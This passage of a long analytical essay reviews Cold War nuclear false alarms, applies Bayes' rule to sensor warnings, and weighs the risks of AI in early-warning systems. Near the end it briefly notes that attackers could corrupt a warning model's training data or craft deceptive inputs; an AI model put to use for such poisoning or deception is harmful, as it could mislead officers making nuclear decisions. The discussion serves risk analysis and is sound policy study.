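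Orlov's published account describes a consultation, with no vote or veto. In many retellings, however, the political officer agrees to fire and Arkhipov alone refuses. The claim that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world" came from Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, at a conference in 2002, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

Arkhipov described a different danger in a 1997 talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. After B-59 surfaced, he recalled, US aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, fired their cannon and blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. He said Savitsky could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once the submarine was under water nobody would have asked whether the planes had been shooting at it or around it. According to a press report in the National Security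 Archive's collection, Arkhipov played down both his own role and how close Savitsky came to firing. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade and was not aboard B-59, later told Savranskaya that Savitsky did call for the torpedo and that Arkhipov calmed him by pointing out that the Americans were signalling.

The American harassment and the presence of the torpedo are well established. The evidence for the order to ready the torpedo rests on Orlov's memory and Ketov's second-hand account, and the National Security Archive calls Orlov's depiction controversial. Even so, the situation was more dangerous than in the other four cases, because the weapon was on board and nobody in Moscow could have corrected a mistake in time.

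### NORAD's simulated attack

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning screens during a period of software testing. The computers automatically sent it to other command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the event to President Jimmy Carter in a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memorandum. Brown wrote that NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. The data was designed to look like a real attack, so there was little in the pattern on the screen to

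distinguish it from one.

The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference, one level below the missile attack conference that would have included the president. Staff at three headquarters noticed problems within about a minute. The screens showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had picked up nothing, and warning satellites had detected no launches. Brown put the time from the first alarm to a firm judgement at less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the moment the test data appeared. By then ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

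Accounts conflict over whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews went on the highest alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but his account dates from the same month as the alarm and deserves more weight than a summary written 35 years later. Missile crews may have received a preliminary notice that did not count as a higher alert. Bomber crews did board their planes in June 1980, so later writers may have confused the two alarms.

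Sources also disagree about the date of the best-known anecdote about the alarm. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that a military assistant, William Odom, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. By Brzezinski's own recollection, retold by Gates, he was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington and Odom monitored the conference call, though neither alarm matches the missile numbers exactly.

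In a note on Brown's report about the 1979 alarm, Carter wrote that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately" (Office of the Historian, *National Security Policy*). A White House official complained that the report made it impossible to work out what had happened. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, General Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

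### The chip that added twos

In June 1980, a failing 46-cent chip caused false alarms in the warning system. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message so they could check that their lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles. US senators Hart and Goldwater found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that NORAD had no way of seeing what it was transmitting. On 28 May, 2,020 false missiles appeared at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, and 9,000 appeared at a backup command post in Maryland. The numbers vanished after six seconds, and nobody raised an alert.

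The fault returned on 3 June. The following sequence comes mainly from Brown's memorandum to Carter, the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

- At the start, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200.
- Within two minutes, the command ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. It did this routinely, even on ambiguous data, so that an attack would not catch the bombers on the ground.
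- After six minutes, the same display showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
- After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and the duty officer there called a conference. The display then showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.
- After 32 minutes, the Pentagon ended the alarm. The Strategic Air Command stood down a minute later.

Officers told Hart and Goldwater that they had disbelieved the displays within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. According to NORAD's timeline, in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, NORAD judged the data false about a minute after the Pentagon's first conference began. Yet the duty officer upgraded that conference to a threat assessment conference roughly ten minutes after opening it.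 According to Hart and Goldwater, the upgrade was meant to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. It had the opposite effect in the Pacific, where it prompted the regional command's airborne command post to take off.

Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared despite a software fix installed after 3 June. NORAD rejected the data within four minutes, but the Strategic Air Command had again sent crews to start their engines and did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first display. Brown told Carter that the incidents had weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious".

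### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more, and rated the data as highly reliable. The alarm was false, probably caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds into a satellite's sensors. Relations with the United States were very poor. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and Soviet intelligence was collecting signs of a surprise Western attack through a programme called RYAN.

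Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors. In later interviews he said that a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system and that ground radars had not confirmed an attack. He also called his decision a gut feeling and put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. The radars could detect missiles only later in their flight, and they never detected any.

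Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had been in charge of Soviet missile defence, confirmed in the 1990s that the alarm had happened and that Petrov was the duty officer. The account of Petrov's reasoning and the estimate that he took about five minutes come from his later recollection. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) states that Petrov did not pass on the alert, but in interviews he described telephoning his superiors to report a malfunction. The difference matters because superiors who knew of the alarm could have overruled him.

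It is unclear what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to retaliate required several sources to agree. The mission had an interest in saying so, and the Soviet files that could settle the question remain closed. Petrov's report of a false alarm probably lowered the risk, but the evidence does not show that he alone prevented a launch.

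### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Its steep path looked to Russian radar operators like that of a missile from an American submarine. Even a single missile could be the start of a war, since its warhead could explode high above Russia and blind the radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified the Russian government weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

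The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated his nuclear briefcase. Radar operators determined within several minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

This is the only one of the five alarms known to have reached a head of state while it was under way. The main public evidence is Yeltsin's remark to reporters the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. He was then fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to appear in command. An active briefcase also does less than many accounts imply. It lets a president confer with commanders and send an order, but it does not prepare missiles for launch.

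### Luck or control?

Whether these cases are frightening or reassuring depends partly on a wider disagreement about dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He argued that accidents are a normal product of systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee (interactive complexity) and whose failures spread faster than people can intervene (tight coupling). Adding safety devices may not help, because they can also fail or interact with other parts.

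Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed high-reliability theory by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids that had very few serious accidents. They attributed this record to backup equipment and staff, constant training, authority for people on the spot to make decisions, a habit of learning from errors, and leaders who put safety first.

Sagan compared the two theories against the history of US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that normal accident theory explained more of it. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that some crises ended safely for reasons nobody controlled, and that people who credit good management become overconfident. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, disagrees. He mainly credits safeguards and cautious leaders, and argues that writers have exaggerated several of the stories.

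The June 1980 alarms closely fit Perrow's idea of complexity. A message meant to test the lines produced false warnings of attack, and NORAD did not see them because its data came by a separate route. But the failure did not spread far. Crews started engines and one command aircraft took off, while everything else waited for human decisions. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. That was too strong, but he was right that several decisions still separated starting the engines from launching an attack.

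Redundancy worked well in the American cases. In 1979 and 1980, officers rejected the alarms on their displays by checking satellites and radars that the fault had not affected. Soviet radars could have provided a similar check in 1983, but Petrov reported before they could have confirmed or ruled out an attack. The rocket detected in 1995 was real, so a second sensor could not have exposed a false detection, and continued tracking resolved the alarm. The crew of B-59 had no second source of information and could not contact Moscow, so the only safeguards were the people on board.

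This makes B-59 the best evidence for luck. Arkhipov was aboard because he was the brigade's chief of staff, and none of the other submarines carried an officer in that position. His presence may have been decisive if Ketov was right, but Savitsky's own self-control deserves much of the credit if Orlov was. Supporters of the control view can count self-control as restraint, but no organisation can rely on every captain having it after days of heat, exhaustion and explosions.

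The evidence that the military learned from these false alarms is mixed. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a GAO report, records that NORAD built a separate site for testing software after the 1979 alarm, and no fighters took off in June 1980. But bomber crews started their engines on 6 June because of a fault that NORAD already knew about. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan objects that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator when the design of the command system was at fault. After the second alarm, the Joint Chiefs did change the procedure by telling commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings that sensors had not confirmed.

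Sagan also argues that the same faults could have been far more dangerous at another time, such as during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Hart and Goldwater's figures allow a rough check on the first possibility. From January 1979 to June 1980, US command posts held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, about one every four days. NORAD estimated that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. If these events were unrelated and every fault lasted half an hour, a fault would coincide with such a detection about once in 60 to 90 years. Most faults were probably shorter, so the overlap would be rarer.

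In a crisis, however, the events would be related, because both sides would be moving forces and watching each other's precautions. In November 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In his memorandum *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. He may have been right about the motive, but American procedures could not control how Soviet officers would interpret bombers starting their engines.

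Tertrais makes a good case that some stories are exaggerated. The stories of Arkhipov's veto, Petrov's supposed silence and the 1979 bomber alert all go beyond the best evidence. Official accounts, however, tend to play incidents down. In 1979, unnamed officials told newspapers that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top leaders, and the alarm of 28 May 1980 stayed secret for decades.

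Counting cases cannot settle the dispute, because researchers can count only the events that someone recorded and released. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), Brzezinski told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960. NORAD later estimated two or three computer faults a year, which would imply 36 to 54 false alarms from that cause alone over the same period, although the rate may have been different in the 1960s. NORAD kept no records of such faults before June 1980. The missing cases could support either side, since an unrecorded event might have been a narrow escape or a trivial error that a clerk caught in seconds.

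Survival is weaker evidence of control than it seems. If each of *n* independent events has the same probability, *p*, of ending in nuclear use, the probability that all end safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the 95 per cent confidence level, five safe outcomes rule out only values of *p* above about 45 per cent. The 147 conferences rule out values above about 2 per cent, but most of them involved much less danger than B-59 did. Historians also chose the five famous cases because they looked dangerous, and if one had led to a full-scale nuclear war, there might have been nobody left to study it. Five safe outcomes are therefore compatible with both luck and control. The better evidence is how each alarm ended. Independent sensors ended those of 1979 and 1980, and the judgement of a few exhausted men ended the one on B-59.

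## How much a warning proves

Officers rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because other sensors had detected nothing. If a second sensor had agreed with the first, they would have had to judge how much the agreement proved. That depends on how often each sensor errs, whether the sensors tend to err together, and how probable an attack was before the warning arrived (the base rate, or prior).

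### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack once an alarm has sounded. In words, it is the share of all alarms, real and false, that come from real attacks. In symbols, with A for an attack and W for a warning:

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | not A) × P(not A)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(A) is the base rate, P(W | A) is the chance that the sensor detects an attack, and P(W | not A) is the chance of a false alarm.

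Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving a false alarm on any day. If the chance of an attack on a normal day is one in a million, a million such days would bring about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect. An alarm would therefore mean only about a 0.1 per cent chance of attack. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, a million such days would bring about 1,000 false alarms and 1,000 attacks, so the same alarm would mean about a 50 per cent chance of attack.

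When real events are very rare, a sensor with a 1-in-1,000 false-alarm rate can still be wrong nearly every time it sounds. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012), a paper on the search for extraterrestrial signals, attributes the mistake of expecting such a sensor's alarms to be right 999 times in 1,000 to confusing two rates. One is how often a harmless event sets off an alarm, and the other is how often an alarm turns out to be harmless.

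The table extends the example to a second sensor with the same error rates. All the figures are illustrative.

| What the sensors report | Chance of attack on a normal day (prior 1 in 1,000,000) | Chance of attack in a crisis (prior 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| One gives an alarm, and an independent second sensor detects nothing | 0.001% | 1% |
| Both give an alarm, and their errors are fully independent | 50% | 99.9% |
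| Both give an alarm, and one fifth of false alarms come from a shared fault | 0.5% | 83% |
| Both give an alarm, and half of false alarms come from a shared fault | 0.2% | 66% |
| Both give an alarm, and all false alarms come from a shared fault | 0.1% | 50% |

The same alarm is far more persuasive in a crisis. That is reasonable if the crisis has made an attack more likely, but nobody can measure by how much. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on US warning systems, treats such probabilities as degrees of belief and warns that the figures may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. If one adviser in a crisis initially puts the probability of attack at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100, a single alarm should raise the first estimate to 9 per cent and the second to 91 per cent.

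Cold War procedure dealt crudely with the prior probability of attack. The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's (2013) study of inadvertent nuclear war cites Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD reached a high-confidence assessment. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two were enough. A severe crisis could therefore count as one indication and a single false alarm as the other. In the illustrative example, a crisis and a single alarm justify only about 50 per cent confidence.

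NORAD worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, so in a crisis it was prepared to count an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. A broken satellite link, which would have been a maintenance problem in peacetime, would then have raised NORAD's estimate of the danger.

### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

Agreement between sensors is much weaker evidence of an attack when they are subject to common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent channels wrong at once. In the example, a second sensor multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 if it is independent, but by only about five if a shared fault causes one fifth of the false alarms. A third or fourth sensor with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared fault would set off all of them.

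The US military tries to prevent false alarms by requiring confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, a rule called "dual phenomenology". Sunlight on clouds can trigger a false detection by an infrared satellite but will not produce a radar echo. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* also describes space-based detectors for nuclear explosions, which would provide a third kind of evidence, but only after a warhead had exploded.

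Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a redacted 2011 Strategic Command instruction on missile warning. His *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) shows that the rule depends on coverage. Officers rate each type of sensor green when it covers at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat could come, so a green rating can leave up to a quarter of that area uncovered. If a second sensor detects nothing, that is reassuring only if it could have detected the missile. The Soviet radars could not yet have done so when Petrov made his report.

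The instruction also shows links between formally separate systems. One network warns commanders in regions such as Europe and Korea of shorter-range missiles, and another warns national leaders of an attack on North America. The regional network is designed to send reports faster, even though more of them will be false, because the missiles arrive so soon. Both networks take satellite data from the same control station in Colorado, and Hayes points out that a fault or a cyberattack there could affect both. In peacetime, operators on the regional network have to take two separate actions to release a missile report, which guards against accidental messages. In a crisis, the site commander can reduce this to one. The military may have replaced some of these procedures since 2011.

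An AI model that combined satellite and radar data could undermine dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, even if the rule remained in force. If the model reported only a single figure, such as a 97 per cent chance of attack, an officer could not tell whether both sensors had detected missiles or whether the model had given so much weight to a bright infrared signal that it discounted an empty radar screen. The figure would hide the kind of disagreement between sensors that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A programming error or bad training data could also distort the model's reading of both feeds. If several command posts received the model's output, their screens would agree only because they showed the same result.

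Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, see this danger in Chinese research. China has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could require both to confirm a warning. But researchers linked to its military have worked on merging data from many sensors into a single automated identification, mainly to make detection faster and more accurate. Richter and Tom concede that this work does not prove China lacks a two-sensor rule, and that outsiders cannot be confident either way. They would take separate assessments for each type of sensor as a sign that such a rule exists.

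Data fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps working when one fails and saves time. Bayes' rule is a method of fusion, and a model with exact rates for the sensors' separate and shared failures would give a better estimate than simply requiring two confirmations. But the rate of shared failures is very hard to measure and has a large effect on the answer. In the example, when both sensors report an attack on a normal day, the chance that it is real is 50 per cent if the sensors are fully independent. If a shared fault causes even 1 per cent of false alarms, the chance falls to about 8 per cent.

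The same difficulty affects attempts to calculate whether a whole system is safe enough. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose borrowing the event tree, a method from nuclear power regulation. An analyst starts with a fault, such as an AI system inventing threat data, and estimates the chance that each later safeguard misses it. The safeguards might be a backup system that corrects the data and an operator who checks the original sensor reading. If each misses one error in 100, and they fail independently, both will miss one in 10,000. But if the operator sees only data that the backup system has already processed, the operator may miss nearly everything the backup misses, and together they could miss close to one in 100. Saltini and Pan suggest limiting the chance of an accidental launch to one in ten million a year, but accept that states may find the risk impossible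 to calculate with confidence.

A state may have no second type of sensor to confirm a warning about missiles that fly low or manoeuvre. Richter and Tom note that cruise missiles and bombers are hard to detect by satellite because they give off much less heat than ballistic missiles. They think China wants to track such weapons mainly to shoot them down, and would be less likely to base a nuclear launch on the tracking data.

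### What AI could improve, and why it is hard to test

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop whose participants reported that the United States already uses older, rule-based AI to combine data for tactical warning. Newer methods learn patterns from examples. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. To reduce false tracks, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is a missile. Other tools could compare a heat signature with those of known missiles, or look for odd readings that point to a faulty sensor. A tool that checked equipment for faults might have caught the failing chip of 1980 sooner.

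Reducing false alarms would make a warning more credible than detecting a few more attacks would. If the hypothetical sensor's false-alarm rate fell tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, the chance that an alarm in a crisis meant a real attack would rise from 50 to 91 per cent. Raising its detection rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent would leave that chance at about 50 per cent. Even with the tenfold reduction in false alarms, 99 per cent of alarms on normal days would be false.

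Designers usually have to trade missed attacks against false alarms, since a sensor that reacts to fainter signals will pick up more missiles and more noise. The Strategic Command instruction says that this balance is adjustable but false reports "can never be eliminated". States may choose different balances. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical texts on AI, whose authors, unlike American military analysts, worried mostly about missed attacks.

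Any such tool is hard to test, mainly because there are almost no real attacks to test it on. No state has ever launched nuclear missiles at another nuclear-armed state. Ordinary missile launches are common, and Hayes notes that recent wars have involved hundreds in a single day. Tests on these launches can show whether software detects a launch, but not whether it would recognise the start of a nuclear attack, which requires judging intentions as well as identifying objects.

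To establish with 95 per cent confidence that a tool detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, a developer would have to show that it detected about 300 independent attacks in a row. To establish with the same confidence that its daily false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to run it for about 3,000 days, just over eight years, without a false alarm. Replaying old sensor data could shorten the second test, but only for the kinds of noise that sensors have already recorded.

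Developers can make up for the lack of data on real attacks by simulating them, but a model trained on simulations may just learn what the simulator produces and perform well on more simulated attacks. Such a model might have rated the test data on NORAD's screens in 1979 an excellent match for a Soviet attack.

New weapons may also look unlike anything in the training data. Admiral Correll, the head of Strategic Command, lists cruise missiles, hypersonic gliders and weapons that travel through orbit among the threats that warning systems must now handle, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. A model could miss one of these weapons or classify it with high confidence as something familiar.

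Deliberate deception is even harder to test for, because an opponent can search for inputs that make the model fail. A false-alarm rate measured against sunlight and static is a poor guide to how the model will handle signals designed to cause a false alarm. A memo from the same federation, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, warns that attackers could corrupt training data or craft inputs that distort early-warning analysis.

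The attacker might be a third party rather than either side in the crisis. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, considers a third party that tries to provoke war between two nuclear states by tampering with sensors or spreading false information. Hacking a warning satellite would be difficult, but spreading false information can take little effort. In 2016 a fake news story claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was false. The episode shows that a senior official can react before anyone has checked the source, although it involved no warning system and did not come close to nuclear use.

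A tool's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. A well-calibrated tool is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90 per cent confidence. Weather forecasters can check their calibration every day, but there would never be enough real nuclear attacks to check a warning tool's. Its confidence would also depend on the share of attacks in its training data. If developers made half the examples attacks so that the model had enough to learn from, its output could reflect a 50 per cent prior probability of attack unless they corrected for it.

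The workshop's participants concluded that AI is riskiest where stakes are high, real data is scarce and people cannot check the output. Nuclear attack warning meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third when there is little time to check. The participants knew of no agreed American standard for deciding whether a proposed use of AI in nuclear command was safe.

### RYAN

Some tools are designed to estimate the prior itself from signs that an opponent is preparing to attack. The best-documented attempt is RYAN, whose name comes from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, announced it secretly at a conference in May 1981, where its chairman, Yuri Andropov, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, claimed that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. Many Soviet commanders had lived through the German surprise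 attack of 1941. They also expected the new American missiles due in Europe from late 1983 to leave them very little warning.

RYAN rested on the idea that a government could not prepare for nuclear war without changing its routines. In February 1983 the KGB sent its London office a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks, including checks on blood banks, likely evacuation sites and the activities of church leaders and bankers. A later catalogue contained 292 indicators. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, introduce translated files on the programme from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, and Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, draws on similar archives. The indicators included:

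- unusually full car parks at the White House and other government buildings
- officials suddenly leaving dinners and receptions
- more frequent maintenance of nuclear missiles
- the issue of protective suits to troops
- museums closing to evacuate their collections
- the mass slaughter of livestock

Each indicator might accompany preparations for war, but most also have innocent causes. Nobody had past nuclear attacks from which to learn how much weight to give an indicator. The indicators were also not independent. A large military exercise could move troops, change communications and put soldiers in protective suits all at once, so a long list of positive signs might amount to one piece of evidence.

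Reporting incentives also made the warnings less reliable. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Moscow then took alarm at the reports and asked for more, which he called a "vicious circle". Bayes' rule shows why such reports are very weak evidence of an attack. If officers would send an alarming report 90 per cent of the time when an attack was coming and 80 per cent of the time when it was not, each report should raise the odds of an attack by only an eighth. Moscow could badly overestimate the risk if it treated every report as an independent observation.

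The people running RYAN knew about some of these problems. Lev Shapkin, a KGB general, discussed the program in East Berlin in August 1984. The Stasi's foreign intelligence chief recorded the talks in Wolf (1984), *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*. Shapkin warned against being deceived by the many Western measures that might look like preparations for an attack. He also said that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might not trigger every indicator. He therefore wanted a list of indicators limited to steps an attacker could not avoid.

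Accounts differ most over how much the Soviets relied on the computer. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a White House advisory panel. The report describes a Soviet model with more than 40,000 weighted elements, and the board thought the Soviets had been "highly dependent" on it during the war scare. But Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about it had yet to be made, and the services were still arguing about which indicators to include.

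Part of the disagreement may come from treating different activities as one system. The instructions of February 1983 show that, before Able Archer, KGB officers already had orders to collect indicators, even if no computer could yet combine them. Gordievsky also described a large Defence Ministry model that compared the two sides' overall strength, which is a different task from detecting an imminent attack. Miles has the better case on the computer because the East German and Soviet documents are closer to the people who built RYAN than the American board was, but those documents do not show that the human reporting was harmless.

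### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983, in which headquarters staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded Western Europe using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually launched a large nuclear attack. The exercise was annual, but the 1983 version used a new format for nuclear release messages and followed a wider series of manoeuvres in which the United States flew 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence.

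In an essay in Schaefer and colleagues' collection, Nate Jones notes that several of these activities matched RYAN indicators. The match is suggestive, but the catalogue he uses dates from 1984 or later, so it cannot show what officers were looking for in November 1983.

Gordievsky is the main source for the claim that Moscow feared a real attack. He recalled urgent telegrams on 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases and implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. A second witness was Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for US Air Forces in Europe, who saw Warsaw Pact forces raise their alert status and advised against a matching American response. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* suggests that his advice may have prevented an accidental war. The advice was sound whatever Moscow believed, because a higher American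 alert would have given Soviet observers a real sign of preparation to report.

An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 found that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. In a 1990 report, declassified in 2015, the advisory board criticised that view and concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board admitted, however, that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to judge, and it relied on American records and interviews with British and American officials.

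Miles examined East European and Soviet documents and found no sign that leaders thought the Able Archer exercise might conceal an attack, or that they considered striking first. Soviet memoirs that discuss the tensions of 1983 in detail do not mention the exercise, and Kryuchkov later called the shooting down of the Korean airliner the most dangerous episode of the decade. Gordievsky himself described the exercise as a sign of growing paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern".

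Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, argues that because RYAN was not operational, it could hardly have reported an attack, and so there was no nuclear crisis. But the lack of a RYAN report would not rule out a crisis, because military intelligence could have raised an alarm without RYAN. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and no RYAN report from that month has surfaced. On present evidence, some Soviet forces went on alert and some intelligence officers were worried, but the claim that Soviet leaders nearly launched a pre-emptive strike is unsupported.

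### AI tools for strategic warning

Military officials now want AI to do part of what RYAN attempted. Correll told an intelligence conference that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, giving leaders more warning. He also wants to combine data from space sensors with other intelligence. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

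These tools have advantages over RYAN. They can process satellite images and intercepted signals directly, without relying on officers who feel obliged to send bad news. They can also compare today's activity with years of recorded routine, so they can give little weight to a full car park if it is full every budget season. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) sets out a more disciplined approach, in which an analyst keeps updating the probability of an attack on particular places as signals arrive. The analyst chooses when to warn by weighing a false alert against a missed attack and the time leaders would need to respond.

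A model still lacks examples of nuclear attack to learn from. It can learn what is normal and report departures from it, but most departures are exercises, political events or precautions against the other side. Someone has to decide how much each departure should raise the estimated probability of attack, which RYAN's designers could not settle. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop listed predicting an adversary's behaviour among the riskier uses of AI.

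Incentives could distort a model's warnings. Officials who fear missing an attack more than raising a false alarm may set a low threshold for alerts or reward developers whose tools flag the most activity. An opponent could also learn which signs the model detects and hide or fake them.

Combining strategic and tactical warning in one system would also risk counting the same evidence twice. Under the Cold War procedure that Blair described, satellites, radars and strategic intelligence counted as three sources, and any two could produce high confidence. If the same model interpreted all three, one error could raise the estimated prior probability of an attack and then appear to confirm it. For example, an unusual troop movement might raise the model's estimate and so lead it to classify an ambiguous flash of heat as a launch. An officer who treated the high prior and the reported launch as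 separate evidence would be counting the troop movement twice.

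## Deciding within minutes

A leader who expects missiles to land has very little time to check a second sensor or question an assessment. Flight time runs from launch to impact, and warning time is what remains after sensors detect the missiles. Officers and computers use part of the warning time to assess the signal, reach the leader and present the options. The leader must decide in the minutes left, early enough for crews to carry out the order.

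Bruce Blair's timetable for a Russian attack gives a figure for each stage. If the president wants the American silo missiles to leave before they are destroyed, then:

time to think = flight time − detection − assessment − convening − briefing − launch − margin

In minutes, that is 30 − 1 − 3 − 5 − 1 − 10 − 3 = 7. The margin is the time between the last missile launch and the first warhead explosion. The table compares Blair's schedule with two illustrative variations.

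| Stage | Blair's schedule | Advisers take 4 minutes longer to reach | Software assesses the warning instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Convening the conference | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Briefing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Time to think** | **7** | **3** | **10** |
| Sending and carrying out the order | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Margin before impact | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total flight time | 30 | 30 | 30 |

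A four-minute delay is about an eighth of the flight time, but it uses up more than half of the time the president has to think. Delays are likely. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, as one of four biases that affect nuclear deterrence.

Shorter flights, such as those of missiles fired from submarines near the coast, can leave no time to decide, because the other stages take a total of 23 minutes. Russia faces the same problem. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* puts the flight time of American Trident missiles from Norwegian waters to Moscow at about ten minutes. If Russian crews took as long as American ones to launch, the launch alone would take up the whole flight time.

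Some weapons reduce warning time without reducing missile flight time. An analysis from the Irregular Warfare Center lists Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons among them. Hypersonic gliders fly lower than ballistic warheads, so ground radars detect them later.

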